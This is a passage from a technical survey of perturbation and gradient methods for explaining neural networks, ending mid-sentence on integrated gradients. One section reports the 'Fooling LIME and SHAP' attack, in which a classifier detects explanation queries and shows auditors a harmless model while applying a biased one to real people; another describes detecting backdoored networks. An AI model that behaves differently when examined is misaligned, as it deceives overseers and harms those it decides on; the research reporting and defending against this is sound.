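# Exploring input and embedding spaces to explain neural networks: perturbations, robust explanations, counterfactuals and equivalence classes

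## Inputs, embeddings and the ways to change them

Explaining a neural network through its inputs means changing the input and recording what happens to the output. A neural network is a mathematical function with numerical parameters that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Large networks have millions or billions of parameters, and reading them reveals little about why the network labelled a particular photograph "cat" or a particular comment "offensive". But anyone who can run the network can run it again on an altered input. The alteration may be hiding a word, slightly brightening a pixel, rewriting a sentence or slightly shifting the numbers that represent a word inside the network. This research is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine learning predictions understandable to people.

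Most of the work concerns classifiers, networks that assign an input one label from a fixed list. The input space of a classifier is the set of all inputs it could receive, such as every grid of pixels of a given size or every sequence of word pieces up to a maximum length. Nearly all of these inputs would look like noise or nonsense to a person, but the network still assigns each one a label. Many of the classifiers are transformers, which process a sequence of vectors (ordered lists of numbers) in layers and mix information between positions at each layer.

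### From text to embeddings

Before a text reaches the network, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) builds such a vocabulary with byte pair encoding, a method from data compression. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text into a new symbol. The vocabulary size is the number of initial characters plus the number of merges. A fixed vocabulary built this way can cover words that are missing from the training text. For example, the merges learned from a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" include "low" and a word-final "er", so the tokenizer can write the unseen word "lower" as "low" plus "er".

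BERT, a Google language model (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018), uses a related scheme with about 30,000 tokens. The scheme keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. In an example from *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022), "lossless" becomes "loss" and "##less", where the hash signs mark a continuation.

Each token then gets an embedding, the vector that represents it in the network. The embeddings are stored in a table with one row per token. For the lower-case version of BERT in *Multi-label natural language processing to identify diagnosis and procedure codes* (2020), the table has 30,522 rows of 768 numbers, about 23 million in all, and every number is set during training. BERT adds two more vectors to each token's embedding, one for the token's position in the sequence and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second of two sentences. The sum of the three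 vectors enters the first layer.

The word "embedding" can also refer to vectors produced by later layers. As the layers mix information between positions, the vector for "bank" comes to differ between a text on rivers and a text on loans. These later vectors are called contextual embeddings, or hidden states, while the rows of the embedding table are static. Methods that change embeddings mostly change the input vectors, before any mixing.

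### From images to embeddings

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) proposed the Vision Transformer, which treats an image much as BERT treats a sentence. It cuts the image into square patches and handles each patch like a token. An image of 224 × 224 pixels cut into 16 × 16 patches gives a sequence of 196 patches, compared with 50,176 tokens if every pixel were its own token (*Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, 2023). A colour patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network arranges them in a row and multiplies them by a matrix of trained weights to get the patch embedding. It then adds a position embedding, because the order of the patches would otherwise carry no information.

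The embedding of a patch is a linear function of its pixels, not an entry in a table of permitted patches, so a slightly different patch gets a slightly different embedding. In the base version of the model, a patch and its embedding both have 768 numbers, so the embedding matrix is square. If the matrix is invertible, every point in the embedding space corresponds to exactly one patch, although some of those patches would need pixel values darker than black or brighter than white.

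### From embeddings to probabilities

Both models put one extra vector at the front of the sequence, a classification token that stands for no word and no patch. Its state after the last layer serves as a summary of the whole input. A final layer turns this summary into one score per label, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

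Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The predicted label is the one with the highest probability. Adding 5 to all three logits does not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. With two labels, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the difference between the two logits.

### Smooth pixels and separate words

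Image files store brightness in steps, usually 256 of them, but the network accepts any number in between, so we can ask how its output changes when a pixel gets brighter by a thousandth or by any smaller amount. Words don't allow such small changes, since no word lies a thousandth of the way from "good" to "great". Nor does the usual raw code for a word, a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a single 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) therefore adapts a training method from images to text by changing the embeddings instead of the one-hot vectors.

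Embedding space is continuous, so small steps are possible there, but they generally don't end on a word. BERT's vocabulary occupies 30,522 isolated points in a space of 768 dimensions, and a step of random length in a random direction has probability zero of ending on one of them. Many studies also report anisotropy, a crowding of embeddings into a narrow range of directions. Miyato and colleagues accepted that their altered embeddings corresponded to no word, because they only wanted a better classifier. One form of their method lowered the error rate on film reviews from 7.39 to 5.91 percent. Points that correspond to no word can therefore be useful in training, but they are awkward in an explanation because a person cannot read them.

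Researchers have tried two ways around this. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricts the step to directions from the current word towards other words. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) describes this procedure as allowing only combinations of the directions to a word's nearest neighbours. The end point still isn't a word, but the direction has a meaning, such as "from good towards bad". The other way is to step freely and then decode the changed embedding into readable text or a visible image. Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2025) do this in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*. They built their image models so that the embedding layer can run backwards. For text they use the output layers of a BERT model that predicts missing words, and they acknowledge that this kind of decoder adds noise.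 The decoded sentence is a new input, and the network may not give it the same probabilities as the embedding it came from.

### Terms for changes and their effects

A perturbation is a deliberate change, small or large, to an input or an embedding, made to see how the output responds. A large change, such as pasting a grey square over part of a photograph, may produce an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. The network may then respond more to the unfamiliar square than to the loss of what it covers. Many small changes can also add up to an off-distribution input. The algorithms in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021), an earlier work on moving through input space, stop at the boundary of the region where the training data lie.

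An attribution assigns each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. Methods define "contributed" in different ways, so two attributions for the same prediction can conflict even when neither contains a mistake.

The Jacobian collects the effects of all very small changes at once. It is a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each input number, and the entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of output i with respect to input j. For a small step v from the input x,

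f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + Jv.

A direction v is null if Jv = 0, which means that a small step along v leaves the output unchanged to first order. BERT represents a text of 20 tokens with 20 × 768 = 15,360 input numbers. A classifier with three labels outputs three probabilities that sum to one, so only two can vary freely. At least 15,358 independent directions therefore have no first-order effect on the probabilities. The Jacobian is also used to compute the pullback metric, which measures distance between inputs by counting only the change in the output.

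A counterfactual is an input close to the original that receives a different prediction. Taken literally, this definition also covers adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that people see no relevant difference, even though the prediction changes. In practice, useful counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples in that a person can recognise and name the change.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define adversarial examples using an oracle, a source of correct labels such as a human judge. In the familiar kind, the network's label changes although the oracle's does not. They added the invariance-based adversarial example, in which the oracle's label changes but the network's output does not. A network can be oversensitive to irrelevant changes while missing relevant ones, and fixing one fault may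 worsen the other. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than classifiers without that training.

### Same label and same probabilities

A decision region is the set of inputs that receive the same predicted label, whereas an equivalence class is a connected set of inputs that receive exactly the same output. Suppose a network with the labels cat, dog and horse gives one photograph the probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and another 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Both photographs are in the "cat" decision region, but they are in different equivalence classes because the network's output, the full list of probabilities, differs.

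The set of inputs that keep the label and the set that keep the probabilities have different shapes. The label stays "cat" as long as "cat" is more probable than "dog" and "horse". If it leads by some margin, it still leads after a short enough step in any direction, so the region around the photograph extends in every dimension of the input space. Keeping the probabilities of K labels fixed imposes K − 1 equations, since the last probability follows from the others. Each equation usually removes one dimension, so in an input space of n dimensions, a surface of n − K + 1 dimensions remains. On a hiking map, with two coordinates and height as the output, the land above 500 metres is an area, and the points at exactly 620 metres form a contour line within it. Where the output is constant over a region, as height is on a plateau, the equivalence class includes that whole region.

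The map also shows what "connected" means. Two hills can each have a contour at 620 metres, with no way to walk from one to the other while staying at that height. Benfenati and colleagues count these contours as separate equivalence classes, because they define two inputs as equivalent only if a path joins them along which the output never changes.

This thinner set is still large. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and holding the probabilities of 1,000 labels fixed removes only 999 dimensions, which leaves about 149,500. Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards and whose final state consists of the logits plus a large remainder that the classification ignores. They combined the logits from one image with the remainder from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second image but had exactly the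 logits of the first, over all 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For a classifier of this type, the pictures that share the same logits are also connected, because one can gradually change the ignored numbers from one set of values to another while keeping the logits fixed, though the pictures along the way need not look like anything recognisable.

Requiring two inputs to have equal logits is stricter than requiring equal probabilities, because the softmax formula can give the same probabilities for different logits. Requiring equal hidden states at some layer is stricter still, because it makes the outputs of every later layer equal. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) searches for images whose internal representations match that of a target image. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers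 reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did the same for vision and hearing models. They began with white noise and adjusted it until its activations at a chosen layer nearly equalled those of a natural image. People then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. When the images had been matched at a late layer, people's accuracy was close to chance for all ten vision models tested, although the models still assigned the original label.

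Exact agreement is much rarer with real text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in standard text-generating transformers, two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token, under mild assumptions about the model's design and training. They also found no exact match in billions of comparisons on six models. The theorem covers hidden states, not the few probabilities that a classifier computes from them, so two sentences could still have identical probabilities. It does show that a large equivalence class in embedding space may contain very few real sentences, perhaps only the one the search started from. Claims that two texts are equivalent for a network therefore usually mean that they are equivalent within a small tolerance.

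### What one can ask

The methods for exploring inputs answer different questions, and they differ mainly in what they demand of the output.

| Question | What the method returns | Demand on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input mattered? | A score for each word, pixel or patch | None; the method measures the change |
| Which parts suffice? | A set of features to hold fixed | Same label under every allowed change to the rest |
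| What would have changed the answer? | A nearby input | Different label |
| What can the network not tell apart? | A connected set of inputs | Same probabilities throughout |

A classifier might label the film review "superb acting and a superb script" positive. Hiding either "superb" might change the probability very little, because the other one remains, so a method that hides one word at a time would give both a low score. Yet one "superb" might be enough to keep the label positive whatever words fill the other places. Researchers call a set of features with that property a robust explanation. A counterfactual might have to replace both words, for example with "wooden" and "dull", to change the label. Exploring the equivalence class means looking for changes to the embeddings that keep the probability exactly the same. All of these findings could be true of the same network and sentence.

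### A small example network

A function small enough to work through by hand makes the methods easier to compare. It takes three numbers, x1, x2 and x3, and computes a score, a probability and a label:

z = 2·x1 + x2·x3 − 1

p = sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The label is "yes" when z is above 0, or equivalently when p is above 0.5, and "no" otherwise. The input x1 affects the score by itself, while x2 and x3 affect it only through their product. At (1, 1, 1), the score is z = 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, the probability is p = 0.881 and the label is "yes".

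## Hiding or masking parts of the input

The simplest way to test whether a network relies on part of its input is to hide that part and run the network again. Methods that do this need no access to the parameters or inner layers, so they work on any classifier, even one available only through a web interface. They differ in how many parts they hide at once and how they turn the outputs into scores.

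### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier had located the object in a photograph or was using the background. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the output at each position. Where the square covers something the classifier relies on, the probability of the label falls. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) writes this procedure, called occlusion, as a sum over masks. A mask M has one number per pixel, 0 for a hidden pixel and 1 for a visible one. If p is the probability of the label for the whole image and p_M the probability for the masked image, the map of scores is

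H = Σ_M (1 − M) · (1 − p_M / p),

divided at the end by its total. If a square lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.45, every pixel under it gets 0.5 from that mask. Regions can also get negative scores, because hiding them raises the probability. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which used occlusion as a comparison for a gradient method, takes such regions as a possible sign of another class in the image.

In the small example network, zero stands for "absent". The full input (1, 1, 1) has the score z = 2. Setting x1 to zero lowers z by 2, to 0, and setting either x2 or x3 to zero lowers it by 1, to 1. These three drops add up to 4, but setting all three inputs to zero lowers z by only 3, to −1. The difference comes from the interaction of x2 and x3. Their product adds 1 to the score and becomes zero when either input is zero, so occlusion counts the same 1 twice. Interactions can also make occlusion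 understate the effect of a part, as in the film review where one "superb" is enough and hiding either changes almost nothing. Detecting either case requires hiding several parts at once.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random combinations of regions. They multiply the image x by each of N random masks M₁, …, M_N, run the classifier f on every masked copy, and average the masks, giving more weight to those that left the label with a high probability. The score of pixel i is

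S_i = (1 / (N · E[M_i])) · Σ_k f(x ⊙ M_k) · M_k,i,

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E[M_i] is the average mask value at that pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows what this number means: apart from the blurring of the mask edges, it is the average prediction over the masks that leave pixel i visible.

Masking every pixel independently would produce speckled images and an enormous number of possible masks. For each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues therefore drew a 7 × 7 grid of equally likely zeros and ones, enlarged it smoothly to the size of the image and shifted it by a random number of pixels. They used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. In one example, a classifier labelled a photograph of sheep "cow", and the map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep.

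If each input of the example network is visible in half of the masks, the average z is 1.25 when x1 is visible, 0.5 when x2 is visible and 0.5 when x3 is visible. An input that had no effect on z would still score 0.25, the average over all masks. RISE scores therefore rank the inputs but do not measure their contributions. Subtracting the average z over the masks that hide an input removes this offset and gives 2 for x1 and 0.5 each for x2 and x3.

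On ImageNet photographs and the network for which it used 8,000 masks, RISE did better than occlusion and LIME, the method described next. The test reveals pixels in order of their scores and measures how quickly the probability of the label rises. RISE scored 0.727, LIME 0.694 and occlusion 0.662, where higher is better. However, the methods used very different numbers of altered images. LIME used 1,000 samples, and occlusion had only 441 window positions, because its 64-pixel-wide window moved in steps of 8 pixels across an image 224 pixels wide. RISE is still used for comparison. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs it with 4,000 masks as a control, on the reasoning that a method that reads the network's internals gains nothing from them if it explains the network no more faithfully than RISE.

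### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), runs as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make masked copies by removing random selections of words or greying out random superpixels.
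3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).
5. Fit a linear function g of the parts' presence or absence by minimising Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², using at most K parts.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. The kernel width σ sets how close a masked copy must be to count as near, and it can change the result. Suppose LIME uses all eight masked copies of (1, 1, 1) once each and measures straight-line distance. The coefficient of x1 is then 2 whatever the width, while x2 and x3 each get 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). This is close to 0.5 for a wide kernel, 0.73 for σ = 1 and close to 1 for a narrow kernel, where LIME double-counts the interaction just as occlusion does.

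Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the words with the largest coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the "Atheism" class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits of LIME. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", it relies on a property of the whole image, so the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain the label. And if the network is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear function that fits it well, although one can detect this by measuring the remaining error.

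### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley's solution to a problem in game theory, how to divide a joint payoff among players who contribute unequally, settles how to share out interactions. In an explanation the parts of the input are the players and the network's output is the payoff. Let v(S) be the output when only the parts in the set S are present, and let n be the number of parts. The Shapley value of part i is

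φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The same number results from adding the parts in some order, noting how much the output changes when part i arrives, and averaging over all possible orders. In the example network, x1 always adds 2. Of x2 and x3, the one that comes first adds nothing and the one that comes second adds 1. Each comes second in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to the total drop of 3.

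| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: drop in z | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| RISE: average z when visible | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no meaning |
| LIME with σ = 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 3.46 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and several other methods explain a prediction as a sum with one term per part of the input. Only Shapley values give such a sum with these three properties: the terms add up to the network's output (local accuracy), an absent part gets zero (missingness), and if the network changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever other parts are present, its score does not fall (consistency). The theorem takes v as given, so it does not determine what the network should receive in place of an absent part, and a different choice produces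 different Shapley values with the same three properties.

With 20 parts there are already 1,048,576 sets to evaluate, so in practice researchers estimate the values. One way is to average over a random sample of orders. Lundberg and Lee's own method, Kernel SHAP, runs LIME's regression without a limit on the number of parts and with the weight

π(z) = (n − 1) / ( C(n, s) · s · (n − s) )

for a copy with s of its n parts present, where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts out of n. The weights are large for copies with almost everything hidden as well as for those with almost nothing hidden, whereas LIME's weights only favour the latter. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), the regression estimated Shapley values much more accurately than sampled orders did, for decision trees with 10 features and for others that used 3 of 100.

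### Words and passages of a prompt

In text, the parts are usually words, which can be hidden by deleting or replacing them. Deleting a word can make the sentence ungrammatical, and it shifts all later words, which changes their position embeddings. Replacing the word with BERT's mask token keeps the positions intact. This token appeared in BERT's training when it learned to predict missing words, but a classifier built on BERT may have been trained only on complete sentences.

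Large language models write their answers token by token instead of choosing from a list of labels. To find out which passages of a prompt an answer depends on, one can keep the answer y₁, …, y_T fixed and compute how probable it is when only some passages S remain:

v(S) = Σ_t log P(y_t | passages in S, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

Every method above then applies with passages as the parts. Petsiuk and colleagues did the same with image captions, computing the probability of a word such as "horse" from the masked image and the words before it. Long prompts often repeat information. Suppose either of two passages gives the date that the answer contains, and v is 6 higher when at least one of them is present than when neither is. Removing either passage alone doesn't change v, so a method that removes one at a time would score both at zero, although each has a Shapley value of 3.

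Two papers adapt masking to how transformers compute. *ATMAN* (2023) leaves the text unchanged and manipulates attention, the operation by which a transformer mixes information between positions. It uses perturbation to save memory. Gradient-based methods must store the network's intermediate results, which often means keeping half of the graphics processor's memory free during normal use, while perturbation only needs more runs. *Progressive Inference* (2024) uses the fact that decoder-only models, such as GPT, pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones. A prediction made at the fiftieth token is therefore a prediction for the text with everything after that token hidden, and one run yields a series of such predictions. A slower version collects the series for several masked copies of the text.

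### What to put in place of a hidden part

Masked inputs are often off-distribution, and the masking can create false evidence for another label. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch of the original image on a plain background, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon. Blurring the hidden area avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so the blur hides too little. Others have used random pixels, a variant that *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) traces to Zhou and colleagues. The fill colour is sometimes accidental. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that multiplying an image by a mask after preprocessing, which rescales the pixel values, fills the gaps with whatever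 colour preprocessing turns into zero.

A fixed filler also cannot hide a part of the input that already equals the filler. For the input (1, 0, 1), setting x2 to zero changes nothing, even though the product contributes nothing because x2 = 0. Likewise, a black filler gives no information about the black parts of a photograph. Other methods use an optimiser to choose the mask or move gradually from a filler to the image, as integrated gradients does, but both still need a filler.

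Vision Transformers accept sequences of different lengths, so parts of an image can be removed without filling the gaps. In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues (2023) leave out some of the tokens in each run. They do this after the network has turned the patches into embeddings and added the position embeddings, so each remaining token still carries its location. Shorter sequences also take less time to process, which allows more samples. On ViT and DeiT, their method did better than earlier explanation methods for transformers on several measures. Englebert and colleagues say that leaving out tokens avoids outlier inputs. It does remove the grey squares, but a set of 90 patches may still be unusual input for a network trained on complete sets of 196.

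For data in tables, the natural filler is a value from another row, but this can produce impossible combinations, such as a ten-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the known features, which would exclude such combinations. But to compute it they usually assume that the features are independent, which allows impossible combinations again. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) estimates Shapley values without that assumption. The samples are more realistic, but they can give credit to features the network ignores. Suppose a fourth input to the example network, x4, always equals x1 in the data, but the network doesn't use it. Knowing x4 reveals x1, so the expected output changes, and x4 gets half the credit that belongs to x1. A user who wants to know what the network computes may therefore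 prefer to allow impossible combinations.

### A classifier that deceives LIME and SHAP

If masked copies look different from real data, a dishonest developer can detect them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory classifier and has to let a regulator examine it from outside. They combined the biased classifier f with a harmless one, ψ:

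e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Real applicants get the biased decision. LIME and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's family of methods) mostly query the combined classifier with masked copies, so they mostly explain ψ. To tell real inputs from masked copies, Slack and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on the training data and perturbed copies of it.

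They tested the attack on records of 6,172 defendants from Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For the first two datasets, f decided by race alone, and for the third, by gender alone. In all three, ψ used features unrelated to race or gender. They report that the standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important in any test case. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. Using realistic samples, such as those designed for dependent features, should also make the attack harder, because the developer would find them harder to distinguish from real inputs. The attack requires a developer who intends to deceive. For networks built without that intent, it shows only that an explanation computed from masked copies can be entirely wrong about how the network treats real inputs.

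### Noise in the hidden activations

Masks and fillers are unnecessary if the perturbation happens inside the network. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, leave the input and the parameters unchanged and add random noise to the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on:

ã = φ(z) + σξ,

where φ(z) is the normal activation, ξ is random noise and σ sets its strength. They repeat the run many times and count how often each label comes out. Input noise is a restricted case of this, because a small change to the input can only move the hidden activations in directions that the Jacobian of the earlier layers allows. Noise in the activations can move them anywhere.

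When the noise is weak, the output still depends on the input. Ren and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, deleted all the images of one class and gave its label to half the images of another, so that two labels stood for the same kind of picture. As the activation noise increased, predictions moved steadily from one label to the other, while noise in the input or the parameters produced no consistent shift. In another experiment, they measured how much noise it took for an image to lose its original label in at least half of the runs. This amount fell steadily as the share of random labels in the training data rose.

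Ren and colleagues prove that as noise in the input grows stronger, the predictions of a network with ReLU activations, a common type that sets negative numbers to zero, approach a fixed distribution that depends only on the network. They used this to look for backdoors, which an attacker plants by altering the training data so that a hidden trigger pattern makes the network predict a particular label. Under strong noise, ordinary networks spread their predictions over many classes, while networks with backdoors from any of five attacks predicted mostly the attacker's label. The effect was weaker in vision transformers.

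APEX does not score words or pixels, so it cannot replace occlusion or LIME. It also has the off-distribution problem, since adding noise may create activations that no real input would produce. With strong noise this is intentional, because the aim is to learn about the network rather than any one image.

### How to cut up the input and how many samples to take

Scores also depend on the size of the hidden parts. *Grad-CAM* compared occluding squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 pixels a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. A small part may contain too little of an object to affect the output when hidden alone, while a large one covers some of the background along with the object. In a text, a whole sentence may get a high score because of a single word.

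Random sampling also makes explanations vary. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling around the input as one source of uncertainty in LIME, so two runs on the same prediction can rank the features differently. RISE averages over its masks, so halving the random error takes four times as many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues found that their average test scores barely changed across three runs, but some individual maps still had background noise after thousands of masks.

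Recent work on images replaces random sampling with a search. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a greedy method that divides the image into about 64 regions and reveals them one by one, always choosing the region that raises the label's probability most. This method needs about 4,000 runs per image and can miss regions that only help in combination. Trying every combination is infeasible because there are more than four billion ways to choose 8 regions out of 64. The paper's first method, TRACE, draws random sets of k regions, keeps the sets with the highest probabilities, makes their regions more likely to be drawn next time, and repeats. Its second method, CoPAIR, merges the regions into larger groups and tries the best groups singly and in pairs. The greedy method can then continue from the set that either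 method finds.

Gu and colleagues report the same kind of insertion score as Petsiuk and colleagues. For correctly classified images and the image model CLIP ViT-L/14, starting from TRACE raised the score from 0.843 to 0.868, with fewer runs in total. For the older ResNet-101, TRACE raised it only from 0.841 to 0.848, and CoPAIR gave no improvement. A gain on this test is partly to be expected, because the search maximises the probability of the label when only the chosen regions are visible, which is also what the insertion score measures. The reverse test removes the highest-ranked regions first, and a quicker drop in probability gives a lower, better score. On this test, ResNet-101 did slightly worse with TRACE (0.142) than without it (0.130).

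The method also works on language models that accept images. Gu and colleagues collected cases in which two such models had wrongly answered questions about objects in a picture, and applied a single TRACE mask to each picture. The answer became correct in 255 of 270 cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and in 288 of 300 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Two methods that use gradients or internal activations corrected between 68 and 73 percent, even though they could try a series of masks. These models can therefore often answer correctly from part of the picture. However, the hidden part did not necessarily cause the error, since a search over many masks may find one that changes the answer for some other reason, such as the shape of the visible area.

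### What a response means

Two perturbations can change the output by the same amount for different reasons. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) compares an image with a copy that differs in one respect, such as the background. Both start as the same blurred image and become clear in matching steps. The method records the difference between the two outputs at each step and uses the final difference, d, to sort the earlier ones. If d is large enough to matter, differences with the same sign as d count as evidence and those with the opposite sign as contradiction. If d is close to zero, all earlier differences count as fragility, because the network reacted to something that hardly changes the final output. The averages for evidence, contradiction and fragility add up to the average size of the differences.

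The main test used 72 image classifiers and pictures in which the object stayed the same while the background changed. In 96.4 percent of 8,289 comparisons of cases with almost equal response sizes, the largest of the three components matched a behaviour that separate tests had detected. The figure for size alone was 35.0 percent, which is necessarily close to guessing because a single number cannot indicate which of three behaviours is present. A different comparison, within narrow bands of response size, gave 0.677 for the three components and 0.517 for size, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

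Much of what a masking method measures can come from how it hides the input. Lei You kept the networks and the final images the same but uncovered the images patch by patch instead of sharpening them all at once. The total response grew by almost 80 percent and fragility more than quadrupled, but evidence hardly changed. The two procedures produced very different rankings of the classifiers by total response (rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.26), while their rankings by evidence largely agreed (0.86 and 0.77).

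The same dependence affects comparisons between methods. Lei You also used evidence to rank the parts of an image and compared the rankings with the effects of changing each part separately. On pictures of artificial birds, DECAF with nine steps reached a rank correlation of 0.41, while RISE and Kernel SHAP, with 512 samples each, reached 0.30. On ImageNet photographs, Kernel SHAP reached 0.45, DECAF 0.38 and RISE 0.18, but Kernel SHAP hid patches in exactly the same way as the test. Occlusion, which hides each patch once, reached 0.37.

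## Using gradients to choose what to change

Occlusion runs the network once for every part it hides. Derivatives can measure the effect of a small change to each input number, all in one backward pass. The layers of a network are functions applied one after another, so we can use the chain rule to work back through them and find the derivative of an output with respect to the input. Training uses the same procedure, backpropagation, to adjust the parameters. Each pass gives the gradient of one output, which is a row of the Jacobian, and takes about the same amount of computation however many inputs are compared. Unlike occlusion, the method needs access to the parameters.

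### Gradient maps

The simplest gradient map scores each pixel by the derivative of the label's score with respect to that pixel. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, credit it to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman. In the small example network, the gradient of z is (2, x3, x2), which is (2, 1, 1) at the input (1, 1, 1). Occlusion gives the same scores at that input, but not at (1, 0, 1), where it gives x2 a score of 0. The gradient there is (2, 1, 0), which shows that raising x2 would raise z.

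A derivative measures how sensitive the output is to each input, which differs from how much each input contributes to it. Fong and Vedaldi point out that a linear classifier, f(x) = w · x + b, has the gradient w for every image, so its gradient map would be the same for a photograph of a sheep and a photograph of an empty field. They think a milder form of this problem explains why the gradient maps of neural networks look diffuse, with strong responses where the image contains nothing obvious.

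They then ask a narrower question: what happens if we dim each pixel slightly? Multiplying the image by a mask m and taking the derivative with respect to m, at the point where every pixel is fully visible, gives

∇f(x) ⊙ x,

or gradient times input. For a linear classifier this is w_i · x_i, exactly what pixel i adds to the score. For the example network at (1, 1, 1) it is again (2, 1, 1), so gradient times input double-counts the interaction of x2 and x3 just as occlusion does.

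### Saturation

A gradient can be close to zero even when an input matters a great deal. The derivative of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the gradient of the probability is

∇p = p(1 − p) · ∇z.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, 0.25, when p is 0.5, and it shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

| Input | z | p | Gradient of z | Gradient of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1, 1) | −4 | 0.018 | (2, 1, 1) | (0.035, 0.018, 0.018) |
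| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.500 | (2, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0.881 | (2, 1, 1) | (0.210, 0.105, 0.105) |
| (3, 1, 1) | 6 | 0.998 | (2, 1, 1) | (0.005, 0.002, 0.002) |

The more certain the network is, the less its probability responds to small changes. With two labels, the inputs keep the same ranking, and taking the gradient of z instead of p removes the problem. But saturation also happens inside networks, where switching to z doesn't help. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input and has produced the whole output.

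### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to collect the gradient along the way. They choose a baseline x′, such as a black image or a text whose embeddings are all zero, and move in a straight line from the baseline to the input x. The score of input i is

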